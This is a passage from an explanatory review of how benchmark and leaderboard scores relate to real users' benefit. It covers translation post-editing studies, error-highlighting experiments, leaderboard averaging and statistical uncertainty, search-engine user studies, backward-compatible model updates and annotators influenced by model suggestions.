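*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares systems, but by the quality of the finished text. DeepL produced the best raw translations of specialised texts, but after post-editing its texts scored 84.53 on average, slightly below those that started from Systran. Professional translators produced weaker final texts when the machine output was weaker. A second group, experts in NLP, corrected the poor output of a third system, eTranslation, without any apparent loss of quality. The value of a better raw translation therefore seems to depend partly on who corrects it. Researchers have also measured translators' productivity across language models of different sizes, a design closer to that of the two older experiments.

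The largest body of evidence comes from paid work. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) analysed the records of a British agency, TranslateMedia, from 2019 to mid-2021. The records covered 66 million words of human translation and 24 million words of post-editing by 879 linguists in 11 language pairs. Post-editors processed 66% more words per hour on average, or about 40% less time per word. From English into French the increase was 130%, but from English into Swedish post-editing was 7% slower.

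These figures may overstate the time post-editing saves, because the agency chose projects for it case by case and tended to pick well-structured, repetitive texts. The software also stopped timing after two minutes without activity, so the figures leave out longer spells of research under either method. Still, they show that post-editing often saved time in practice with systems that would now be considered weak.

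Terribile also tested edit distance, which had predicted doctors' correction times better than any other metric. For translators, the rank correlation between speed and edits to the machine output was only moderate, at −0.37. When the count included edits to matches from the translators' database of earlier work, the correlation was weak, at −0.19. Some agencies use edit distance to set translators' fees. A correct segment has an edit distance of zero but still takes *V* seconds to check, so a translator paid purely by edit distance would not be paid for that time.

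### Highlighting the likely errors

A program might reduce the time translators spend checking by showing them where to look. *Word-level quality estimation* tries to do this by marking the words in a translation that are probably wrong. Annual shared tasks score such programs on how well their marks agree with human annotations. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) object that scoring them this way takes for granted that sufficiently accurate marks will help translators.

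To test that assumption, they recruited 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. Six prepared one set of highlights, 24 did the timed post-editing and 12 judged the results. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, translated by an open neural model. In the main task each of the 24 corrected about 6,800 words under one of four conditions:

- no highlights
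- highlights from a program trained on errors that people had annotated
- highlights on words where the translation model was least certain, judging by how much its probabilities varied between repeated runs
- highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed

The last condition represents a quality-estimation program far better than any available. Each condition had one fast, one average and one slow translator per language, based on a trial run.

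None of the highlights made translators consistently faster, not even those based on human edits. Sarti and colleagues compared each translator's speed with highlights to their speed on texts they later edited without them. With highlights, two-thirds of the translators were slower on biomedical texts, by a factor of up to two, and two-thirds were faster on social media posts, by a factor of up to three. The researchers suspect that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase highlighted in a post.

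To measure quality, they planted 13 critical errors in the texts, such as a deleted "no" or two swapped numbers. They also had the judges count the errors that remained in a sample of 148 segments.

| Highlights | Planted errors marked | Planted errors fixed | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Trained program | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
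| Model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| Earlier translators' edits | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |

(The raw machine translations had 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.)

The uncertainty method marked every planted error, while the trained program missed more than a third. The uncertainty method would rank far higher on a leaderboard for finding critical errors, but translators benefited equally from both, fixing 60% of the planted errors in each group. Outside the planted errors, the human-based highlights seemed to help a great deal in Italian and not at all in Dutch. With three translators in each group, one unusually careful or careless person could account for much of that difference.

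Most of the translators, including those given the human-based highlights, did not think the highlights had improved their speed or their work. One called them "more of an eye distraction", and some said they ignored the marks and checked every sentence. The break-even sum may explain this, because highlights reduce *V* only if the translator can safely skim the unmarked text. A professional who is responsible for the whole translation can't do that after finding even a few errors that the program missed, so the marks just add to the reading.

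Raising the accuracy further may not be possible, because translators don't agree on what needs changing. On a scale where 1 is perfect, each earlier translator's edits matched the consensus of the three with an average precision of only 0.53 to 0.55. The automatic methods scored between 0.16 and 0.31.

A follow-up with a large language model had similar results. In *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) asked eight professionals to correct Dutch translations of eight 200-word texts, with two texts in each of four conditions. Highlighting possible errors made no measurable difference to average speed or overall quality, with or without suggested corrections, although six of the eight translators believed the suggestions had made them faster. But translators fixed about 90% of planted critical errors with highlights alone and 84% with suggested corrections as well, compared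 with 62.5% without highlights. The 90% figure is probably the most that highlights could achieve, because the researchers had added marks by hand wherever the programs missed a planted error.

In both experiments, the highlights were useful in a way that neither leaderboard scores nor time measurements would have shown. For a drug leaflet or a contract, catching more of the critical errors in the same time could matter more than working faster.

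Companies that sell this technology report mixed experience. Slator's *Does Word-Level Quality Estimation Really Improve AI Translation Post-Editing* is a trade-press report on the first of these experiments. In it, Ricardo Rei of Unbabel says highlights improved the quality of the company's translations, but that the company had no data on editing time. For difficult content such as marketing, Unbabel shows only the highlights its program is most confident about. Adam Bittlingmayer of ModelFront would rather not disturb translators. ModelFront's customers use quality estimation to decide which segments can skip human editing.

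Skipping segments attacks *V* directly. Take the earlier example with 30% of segments faulty, and suppose a program releases the safer half unread. If 5% of the released segments and 55% of the rest are faulty, the average time over all segments is

0.5 × (15 + 0.55 × 70) = 26.75 seconds

instead of 36. Most of the saving comes from checking that nobody does any more. The price is that one segment in 40 reaches the client with an error that no translator has had a chance to see. Here the accuracy of the program matters directly to the user, because nobody corrects its mistakes.

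### What the break-even sum leaves out

The sum uses averages, which can hide a loss in most of the work. From English into Polish, the agency's post-editors were 18% faster on average than its translators, but only because of a small number of extremely fast jobs. At least one of these, at 9,721 words an hour, was almost certainly a recording error, because that is close to the fastest anyone could read both the source and the translation, and this post-editor had also made changes. In the other 89% of jobs, post-editors averaged 520 words an hour, fewer than the 622 that translators averaged from scratch. As Terribile points out, even if all the fast jobs were genuine, post-editing was counterproductive in the great majority of cases.

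Segments within a text also vary in difficulty. Ideally, a translator would post-edit the easy ones and translate the hard ones from scratch, but they have to spend *V* on each segment to find out which kind it is. A system with a higher average score could still be the worse choice if its bad segments look good at first glance.

The share of segments that need repair also depends on how the translators work and what the client expects, not only on the system. In the *QE4PE* experiment, Italian translators without highlights changed 5% of the characters, and those with highlights changed 12% to 16% of the same machine output. Suppose a publisher would want changes in 70% of the segments in our example, while a company that needs a text for internal use would want them in only 30%. The system's benchmark score would be the same for both, but post-editing would take 64 seconds per segment for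 the publisher, which is slower than translating from scratch, and 36 seconds for the company. The company might also accept a quicker translation from scratch, which would narrow its gain.

Lower standards don't necessarily reduce editing, either. Four of the nine translators in the 2016 experiment said they were not comfortable post-editing to a less-than-perfect standard. A translator who keeps improving a text beyond what the client ordered uses up some of the time the machine saved.

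The sum also assumes that the translator finds every error. If a share *m* of the faulty segments slips through, the measured time falls to

*V* + *e*(1 − *m*)*C*

With the old system in the example (*e* = 0.30), a translator who misses a third of the faulty segments takes 15 + 0.2 × 70 = 29 seconds. A careful translator would need the same time with the better system, so a study that measures only speed cannot distinguish the two cases. Professionals did miss errors when they worked without highlights, leaving more than a third of the planted errors uncorrected in one experiment and more than half in the other.

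Someone else may have to deal with those errors later. At the agency Terribile studied, a second linguist revised every text, and revising post-edited texts was 38% faster than revising human translations. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have been better, perhaps because the originals were simpler, or that the revisers may have taken less care with them. Not every agency has this second check. The international standard for post-editing requires a result comparable to human translation, but Terribile notes that the standards list revision as a key step only for human translation. If an agency skips revision, the time saved looks larger, and any error the post-editor missed reaches the client.

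Fatigue could change both *V* and *m* over a working day. A tired translator may need longer to check each segment, or may check at the same pace and miss more. We learn little about this from the experiments because the researchers tried to limit its effect. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn randomised the order of the texts, and van Tellingen and colleagues told their translators to take breaks but still list fatigue among the study's limitations. Translating from scratch is also tiring, so a full day's work might favour either method. Time is also a poor measure of strain. *Faster, but not less demanding* (2025) compares post-editing with translation for gender-fair language, and its title describes a result that the break-even sum would count simply as a gain.

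## What an average rank hides from an individual user

How much a translator gains from a system depends on the text, the client and the translator, but a leaderboard shows everyone the same ranking. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) describe this mismatch in terms of *utility*, the economist's word for the benefit a consumer gets from a product. They treat both NLP practitioners, the people who use models in practice, and leaderboards as consumers of models. They concede that treating an inanimate leaderboard as a consumer is unorthodox, but it lets them compare what raises a model's rank with what practitioners need.

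### Two utility functions

In symbols, their argument looks like this:

leaderboard's utility = *f*(rank)

practitioner's utility = *g*(accuracy, speed, compactness, energy efficiency, robustness, fairness, ...)

Nobody knows the exact shape of *f* or *g*. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume only that both are "monotonic non-decreasing", which means that a better rank never lowers *f*, and improving one input never lowers *g* if the others stay the same.

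Suppose the top three systems on a leaderboard have accuracies of 92%, 90% and 85%. If the third improves to 89%, it makes four fewer errors in every hundred answers, but its rank and therefore *f* stay the same. If the second improves to 92.1%, it takes first place and *f* rises. *f* also doesn't depend on speed, size or energy use, so a model can rank first and still be too expensive for most people to run.

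Practitioners still build models that are cheaper to run. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster and retains 97% of BERT's language understanding, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that most leaderboards gave nobody a reason to make it.

They also write that any gain in accuracy, however small, gives a practitioner some extra utility. That claim is stronger than their own assumption, and it isn't always true. A linguist who glosses from scratch because checking a model's output takes too long gains nothing from a model with slightly fewer errors. The practitioner's utility function can have steps too, but they occur where a model becomes worth using, whatever its rank.

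The function *g* also differs between users of the same technology. In machine translation, for example, one ranking by translation quality cannot serve all four of the uses described in *A Discussion on Building Practical NLP Leaderboards* (Santy and Bhattacharya, 2021). An app that translates menus on a phone needs a small model that uses little battery power. Live subtitles have to appear quickly and not keep changing while people read them. In a conversation with the police, a system should decline to translate when its confidence is low. A professional translator who wants suggestions needs several different ones quickly.

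### What leaderboards now report about cost

Since no single ranking can satisfy everyone, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed that leaderboards require developers to report training time, model size, response time and energy use. Users could then filter out models that are too large for them, weight the other figures by their own priorities and re-rank the systems.

Several leaderboards for general-purpose models now report cost as well as performance. In June 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) began to report the average cost, time and output length per task for every model in its index. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 at $1.78 per task and GPT-5.5 scored 55 at $0.99, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04. Arena, which ranks models by how people use and judge them, now shows each model's cost per agent task and the cheapest models at each level of performance. The ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3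 Leaderboard* plots score against cost and omits systems that cost $10,000 or more to run. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard also reports cost, and according to Princeton, one agent can be 100 times as expensive as another and only 1% better.

compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, a French government ranking based on users' blind votes, estimated in June 2026 that the third-place model used 4,134 milliwatt-hours per 1,000 tokens and the 11th-place model used 84, about a fiftieth as much. The 11th-place model's satisfaction score was only slightly lower (1114 against 1137). But the estimates are based on each model's size and architecture, which companies keep secret for proprietary models, so eight of the top ten have no energy figure.

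A leaderboard can also turn a measured quantity, such as energy use, into a rank. The AI Energy Score leaderboard lists the energy each model uses for 1,000 queries and rates each model from one to five stars. Hugging Face explains that the stars compare a model with the others tested so far and change with every update. A model can therefore lose a star without using more electricity.

These figures are an improvement for anyone who pays for computing, but none of them includes the time people spend checking and correcting the output. That time determined whether the tools were useful to the linguists and translators.

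### Averages over languages and tasks

Many benchmarks average a system's results over several languages or tasks, and the ranking by average can be the reverse of the ranking for the language or task a particular user needs. The paper on PolyGloss, the successor to GlossLM, gives a clear example. Ginn and colleagues tested several models on nine languages and reported the glossing error rate for each. Their table groups the languages by whether GlossLM's original training data included them.

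| Model | Arapaho | Three languages in GlossLM's training data | Other six languages | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlossLM | 0.161 | 0.140 | 0.889 | 0.639 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.489 | 0.521 | 0.579 | 0.559 |
| PolyGloss | 0.152 | 0.128 | 0.287 | 0.234 |

Gemma 3 4B, a small general-purpose model from Google, beats GlossLM on average across all nine languages, but it makes three times as many errors as GlossLM on Arapaho. Someone who used the average to choose between the two for work on Arapaho would pick the less accurate one.

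The comparison puts GlossLM at a disadvantage, because it had seen only three of the nine languages: Arapaho, Tsez and, judging by the error rates, Uspanteko. (The paper's caption lists Gitksan instead of Uspanteko, but GlossLM's error rate on Gitksan was 0.870.) Gemma also received ten similar glossed examples with each sentence. Still, the average depends as much on the choice of languages as on the models. Without Ainu and Ruuli, which Ginn and colleagues added to the original seven, Gemma's lead shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02. Without Nyangbo as well, GlossLM has the lower average error rate, 0.52 against 0.59.

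PolyGloss has the lowest error rate in all nine languages, so it ranks first however the languages are weighted. An average can mislead about the order of two systems only when one is better in some languages and worse in others.

A benchmark can also combine languages by *pooling*, which means counting every test word once, whatever its language. In the 2023 glossing competition, Arapaho supplied 17,597 of the 28,106 test words, or 63%, so a pooled score would mostly have measured performance on Arapaho. Ginn and colleagues describe their official score as a "micro average", which usually means pooling. But the published figures equal the plain mean of the seven languages' scores. For the winner in the closed track:

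(78.79 + 80.94 + 21.09 + 78.78 + 81.04 + 85.05 + 73.39) / 7 = 71.30

So Arapaho counted for one-seventh of the result, and so did Gitksan with its 384 test words. Pooling would have changed the order:

| System (closed track) | Official score, plain mean | Pooled score | Arapaho only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tü-CL | 71.3% | 78.2% | 78.8% |
| Coates | 59.6% | 60.7% | 55.6% |
| Organisers' baseline | 47.3% | 66.6% | 71.1% |

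The baseline, a standard model that the organisers supplied for comparison, came last in the official ranking, largely because it got only 6% of Nyangbo words right. Pooling the words from all seven languages would have put it ahead of Coates. Both methods are valid, but the plain mean estimates accuracy on a language drawn at random from these seven, while the pooled score estimates accuracy on a word drawn at random from the test set. A linguist who works on Arapaho needs the accuracy for that language, which is in the last column.

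Sometimes the best system for a language doesn't appear in the official ranking. In the open track, an entry by team LISN had the highest word accuracy on Gitksan (31.5%, against 26.6% for the overall winner) and on Natügu. It had no comparable average because it covered only three of the languages.

Rankings based on public votes also pool their data, and the people who vote determine how much each kind of prompt counts. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 136,000 votes from 2025 on LMArena (now Arena), where people compare answers from two anonymous models. About 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI. More than a thousand were just greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those.

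Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 middle-level categories and ranked the models in each. In some categories, such as home maintenance, the order nearly matched the overall ranking (rank correlation above 0.93). In data processing and analysis, the correlation was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30.

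A general index may leave out the user's task entirely. Artificial Analysis publishes an index of models' decision-making that contains no search task. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) tested 14 of the models on ranking search results by relevance, and the one that led the index came last. Fourteen models were too few to establish whether the two rankings are related in general. The firm's main index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and mostly uses English text. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that the index "may not apply directly to every use case".

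### Leads that come from luck

Suppose the test set does match the user's work. A lead may still be an accident of which items the organisers happened to include. On Gitksan, Tü-CL glossed 81 of the 384 test words correctly (21.1%) and the baseline 65 (16.9%), a difference of 4.2 percentage points. If we treat the words as a random sample and the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

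√[(0.211 × 0.789 + 0.169 × 0.831) / 384] = 0.028

The 95% confidence interval for the 4.2-point difference extends 1.96 standard errors, or 5.5 points, either way. It runs from −1.4 to 9.7, so the data are compatible with no difference. For Arapaho, with 17,597 words, the same calculation gives a margin of less than one point.

But the results are not independent, because both systems glossed the same words. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) explains the better method, a *paired* test. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of the test items, scores both systems on each sample, and records how the difference varies. If Tü-CL correctly glossed every word that the baseline did, plus 16 more, the margin of error would shrink to about ±2 points and the lead would be statistically significant. Checking whether that happened requires each system's result on each word, which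 the published accuracies don't include.

Repeated words also widen the interval. The Gitksan test set is a single story told by one elder, and a system that misses a word once will probably miss it again when it recurs. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for such calculations, cites work in which allowing for repeated measurements of the same item made standard errors more than three times larger. The interval also doesn't cover how well the systems would do with another speaker.

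A model's lead over the next one on a leaderboard is often small enough to be due to chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examined ten-model leaderboards scored by an AI judge and found that four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models could be due to chance. The main cause was the limited number of prompts, and a perfectly consistent judge would barely have helped.

Giving small datasets the same weight as large ones makes a ranking even less certain. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, weights its own small datasets, one with only 40 items, the same as public ones with more than 800. Using only the public data for question answering, the researchers could distinguish 24% of neighbouring models, compared with 5% using all the data. The small datasets may still be closer to what a government office does.

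### Leads that come from trying many times

Reiter's warning about developers who try many variants until one scores well by luck also applies to large companies. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, had let a few of them test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

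Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, without telling the organisers, to see how much scores could differ by luck alone. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. That margin implies a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of ten identical copies would, on average, score about 17 points too high. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality, so a company that picks the best of many versions gains partly from luck and partly from choosing well.

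Developers can also train models for the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. People who ask the kinds of questions that Arena's visitors ask might well notice the improvement, but a clinician or a linguist probably wouldn't.

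Hiding the answers until a shared task ends limits both practices, though a test set used for years loses some of that protection. In *Self-Improving-Leaderboard (SIL)*, Park, Moon and colleagues (2023) argue that repeated competition on one fixed test set produces models that fit the test set rather than the task. They propose new test data every 24 hours. Their position paper includes no experiment, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that some researchers think the problem is overblown.

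### Re-ranking from published results

Organisers could remedy much of this by publishing every system's output on every test item, so that users can make their own rankings. An Arapaho specialist needs only the scores by language, which the glossing papers already provide. With the outputs, the specialist could also count only verbs, replace position-by-position matching with edit distance, or run the paired test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) released all its agents' logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls.

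Jung and colleagues built a tool of the kind Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had proposed, although it weights types of prompt rather than costs. Users select categories, check whether sample prompts resemble their own work, set the weights and watch the ranking change. Ten practitioners tried it in 45-minute sessions. Jung and colleagues report that it helped users choose models suited to their context, but they did not test whether the chosen models worked better afterwards. Setting the weights may also be harder than it looks, as the fact-checkers' use of sliders suggested.

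Re-ranking models by category also makes the rankings less reliable, because a narrower category contains fewer votes. With 53 models and 53 categories, about 140 of the 2,809 combinations would look unusual at the customary 5% level by chance alone. The result for minimax-m1 in mathematics is far too strong to be one of these, but a user who browses until some model stands out may be selecting a lucky result, as the companies did.

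A linguist whose language is not in the benchmark, like the Kotiria specialist, still has to gloss some sentences and score the models on them. The more the models differ, the fewer labels this takes. On Arapaho, 200 hand-checked labels would be more than enough to separate GlossLM from Gemma, since they differ by 33 points and the margin of error would be about 9. GlossLM and PolyGloss differ by only 0.9 points in error rate, so separating them on that measure would take roughly 12,500 labels by the same simple calculation.

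## How users' own behaviour changes the effect of a better system

A better score may make little practical difference to users because people adjust to their tools. This is true even if the lead isn't due to chance and was measured on the kind of text they work with. People put more effort into using a weak tool, and they learn what to tell a tool and when to believe its answers. If they do these things differently with the better system, their gain can be much smaller than the gain in score, or even negative.

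### Searchers who make up for a weaker engine

Much of the evidence comes from search engines. Researchers usually compare these with a *batch evaluation*, in which a program submits a fixed query for each topic and scores the list of documents that comes back. A common score is *average precision*. The program goes down the list and, at each relevant document, notes what share of the documents so far are relevant. It then averages these values over all the relevant documents, counting 0 for any that the engine missed. If there are two relevant documents and the engine ranks them first and fourth, the score is

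(1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75

If it ranks them second and fourth, the score is 0.5. The mean over all topics is the *mean average precision*, or MAP.

Average precision depends heavily on what is at the top of the list. When only one document is relevant, moving it from third place to first triples the score, from 0.33 to 1, but saves the searcher only a glance at two titles.

In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) tested whether better scores on shared tasks help real searchers. They compared a standard ranking formula, TF*IDF, with a newer one, Okapi. On 14 topics from earlier competitions, Okapi's average precision was 0.385, 81% higher than TF*IDF's 0.213. They then asked 12 librarians and 12 graduate students to search newspaper articles with both formulas, through the same interface. The searchers had 20 minutes per topic to find as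 many different answers as they could, such as countries that import Cuban sugar.

Users found 39% of the known answers with Okapi and 33% with the standard formula. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.226), and all of it came from the Cuban sugar topic.

The people searched on six new topics, so comparing their result with the 81% would be misleading. When Hersh and colleagues repeated the batch evaluation on those six topics, Okapi's advantage was only 17.6%. The searchers' average gain was almost the same, at 18.2%, but the experiment was too small to distinguish that gain from chance. The individual topics are better evidence of a mismatch between batch scores and searchers' results. On a topic about declining birth rates, Okapi's average precision was four times as high, yet people did no better with it. On two other topics, Okapi scored 26% and 57% lower, but people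 did no worse.

Turpin and Hersh (2001), in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, looked for the reason a better-scoring search engine may not help its users. They had 24 people answer factual questions with two engines whose MAP scores were 0.27 and 0.35. Again the better engine brought no significant improvement in the number of correct answers. One possible explanation was that the better engine loses its advantage on the queries people write themselves, which vary in quality. The other was that people get better lists but don't need them. Turpin and Hersh favoured the second. The better engine also ranked documents better for the queries people typed, but users of the weaker one could find what they needed further down the list.

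Smith and Kantor (2008) report in *User Adaptation* that people who answered questions with the weaker search engine entered three times as many queries to get comparable results. A batch evaluation submits one query per topic, so it doesn't measure this extra work. If the extra queries took time, the better engine was still more useful, though the number of correct answers would not show it.

Smith and Kantor deliberately made a search engine's results worse. They asked 36 people to use Google to find good sources of information on 12 topics, and offered $40 to whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones. For the middle four topics, one group saw normal results. A second group saw results starting from Google's 300th, presented as if they were the top of the list. A third group mostly saw lists that started from the 300th result, with occasional better ones.

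Neither group with degraded results found significantly fewer good sources than the control group or took significantly longer. Both became better at noticing the good sources that did appear, and the share they marked rose by 37 to 38 percentage points relative to the control group. The group with consistently poor results also entered more queries per minute.

Smith and Kantor conclude that the searchers were as successful with the degraded engines, but their figures are also consistent with a considerable loss. People found an average of 1.7 good sources per search. With consistently poor results, the number fell by 0.6 relative to the control group, with a standard error of 0.4, so the true effect could be anything from no loss to a loss of 1.4. The share of bad sources among those the group marked also rose by 22 percentage points, so anyone relying on the resulting list would have had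 more bad sources to discard. Smith and Kantor suggest that another reason the control group did not do even better is that people who see plenty of good sources may pick a few and stop.

### A harder search task, and studies that did find an effect

A better search engine might matter more in difficult professional work than in finding newspaper articles, which is easy. Van der Vegt, Zuccon and Koopman (2020), in *Do better search engines really equate to better clinical decisions?*, tested this with 85 final-year medical students and 24 doctors and nurses. Each person answered 16 clinical questions, such as whether the drug tamsulosin helps a kidney stone to pass, first from memory and then with a search engine for medical papers. The interface stayed the same, but the engine alternated between a standard formula and one of the best available, whose MAP was 73% higher.

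| | From memory | Standard engine | Better engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 34% | 53% | 54% |
| Average time per question | – | 260 seconds | 253 seconds |

Using a search engine helped participants a great deal, but the better engine did not help them significantly more than the other. On the queries they typed, the better engine's rankings were only 9% better, compared with at least 33% on every laboratory measure. The 9% comes from a different measure, which counts a document as relevant only if participants had found it helpful, so it may understate the better engine's advantage.

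The better engine may have helped when people had less opportunity to compensate. When they had only three minutes to search, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 10% of cases with the better engine and 16% with the standard one. On the eight hardest questions, they answered 38% correctly with the better engine and 31% with the standard one, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

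Some experiments have found clear effects from using a better system. Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues (2008), in *The Good and the Bad System*, ran 56 topics through three search engines and chose the best and the worst engine for each topic. Fifty-six people then had seven minutes per topic to save as many relevant documents as possible.

| Topics | Average precision, worse → better engine | Relevant documents saved | Queries entered |
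|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.05 → 0.20 | 2.21 → 3.37 | 4.09 → 3.27 |
| 14 with the widest gap | 0.05 → 0.47 | 3.16 → 5.00 | 4.08 → 2.64 |
| 14 with the narrowest gap | 0.02 → 0.03 | 1.61 → 1.98 (not significant) | 4.17 → 3.46 |

People saved about 50% more relevant documents with the better engine and entered fewer queries, but average precision had to quadruple to produce that gain. On the 14 topics with the smallest relative improvement (about 30%), people saved almost the same number of documents with either engine (2.32 against 2.50). Al-Maskari and colleagues point out that the engines in the 2001 experiment also differed by about 30% in relative terms, which may be why that experiment found no effect.

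The gains in the table are also larger than a user would get by switching engines. No single engine was the best on every topic, and a real user has to choose one without knowing which topics will come up. Over the searches in which each was used, the three engines' average precision was 0.09, 0.12 and 0.16.

The effect of a better system also depends on the user's task. In a 2006 experiment by Turpin and Scholer, described by Al-Maskari and colleagues, 30 people worked with ready-made lists whose MAP ranged from 0.55 to 0.95. With better lists, they did not find a first relevant document significantly faster, but they found slightly more relevant documents in five minutes. Someone who needs only one document soon finds it even in a mediocre list.

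Smucker and Jethani (2010), in *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited*, limited what people could do with the interface and tightly controlled the search tasks. They found a strong relationship between the precision of the results and people's performance. We should expect this if compensation explains the earlier results, because people who can't rewrite a query have fewer ways to make up for poor results. Smucker and Jethani also found that people judged relevance differently depending on how good the results were, which can shrink the measured benefit of a more precise engine.

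Searchers are therefore most likely to benefit from a higher score when the improvement is large, when they need many documents, or when they have little time or freedom to work around the engine's failures. Otherwise, much of the benefit may be saved effort.

### A more accurate update that makes the user worse off

Someone who has used a tool for months knows some of its weaknesses. A translator may know that it mistranslates idioms, and a doctor may know that it is unreliable for children. They can then do the work themselves where the tool is weak and accept its output elsewhere. They rely on it too much when they accept a wrong answer, and too little when they reject or redo a right one. An update can cause both mistakes, even if it makes the tool more accurate overall.

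*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and follows its wrong advice.

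They tested the idea with a game in which crowdworkers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything would earn, on average,

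0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents

Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin went wrong. Its errors followed a simple pattern, such as misjudging all blue squares.

Halfway through, Bansal and colleagues updated Marvin to 85% accuracy. For some workers, the remaining errors were a subset of the old ones, such as only small blue squares. These workers did better after the update. For others, Marvin began to misjudge objects it had previously judged correctly. These workers had to learn the pattern of errors again, so they did worse than workers whose Marvin stayed at 80%.

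Suppose the payments are the same, 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, and the old Marvin gets exactly those wrong. A worker who has learned this computes the blue squares and accepts the other 80 recommendations, earning 80 × 4 cents, or $3.20.

| Version of Marvin | Errors per 100 objects | Earnings with old habits | Earnings after learning the new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 80% accurate | 20 blue squares | $3.20 | – |
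| New, 85% accurate, errors in old places | 15 of the 20 blue squares | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| New, 85% accurate, errors in new places | 15 red circles | $0.20 | $3.40 |

In the last row, a worker with old habits computes 20 blue squares that Marvin would now get right, and accepts its wrong answers on 15 red circles:

65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents

Each new error in a place the worker trusts costs 20 cents, which is the 4 cents not earned plus the 16 lost. The worker gains nothing from Marvin's improvement on blue squares until they stop computing those answers themselves. Compared with the old version, the worker loses 3 cents per object before noticing the change and gains 0.2 cents per object afterwards. If it takes 50 objects to notice, the worker needs another 750 to break even. Most people would adapt gradually, so the real loss would be smaller.

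A leaderboard would rank both new versions equally, since both are 85% accurate. To tell them apart, Bansal and colleagues propose a *compatibility score*:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

The version that errs only where the old one did scores 80/80, or 1, and the other scores 65/80, or 0.81. Ordinary retraining can produce much lower scores. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict whether convicts would reoffend, borrowers would default or patients would die in hospital. The extra data improved every classifier, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the new classifier failed on 60% of the cases that the old one got right.

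Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on examples the old version got right

The larger λ is, the more training discourages new errors. In the experiments, developers could gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but high compatibility required a considerable loss of accuracy.

Marvin's weaknesses were unusually easy to learn in the game because its errors followed a rule and workers saw the result of every decision immediately. A clinician may wait weeks to find out that a prediction was wrong, and may never have formed an accurate picture of the old system. A translator who checks every sentence has less to lose from an incompatible update than someone who checks selectively. People who check selectively would benefit from a score showing how compatible the update is with the version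 they already use, which they could calculate if item-by-item outputs were published.

### Annotators who follow a model's suggestions

Reliance can also change the score, because people produce the gold standard. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) report an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled passages from community discussions in New York and Boston by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing affordability. Some workers saw only the passage, while others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, either as text or already highlighted in the form. Five people labelled each passage, and a label entered the gold standard if at least three chose it.

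The suggestions did not save time. On the New York passages, workers averaged 54 seconds per passage without suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, and 91 seconds with suggestions from Llama. An extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain part of the increase. Workers who saw suggestions nevertheless felt more confident in their answers, so a survey of their opinions would have favoured the tool.

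The annotators also adopted many of the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels to evaluate the models, the models' scores rose significantly, although the models' output was the same. Suppose a model proposes one label for each of 100 passages. If annotators working alone would choose the same label for 60 of them, the model scores 60%. If the annotators see the model's suggestions first and adopt them in half of the 40 cases where they would have disagreed, it scores 80%.

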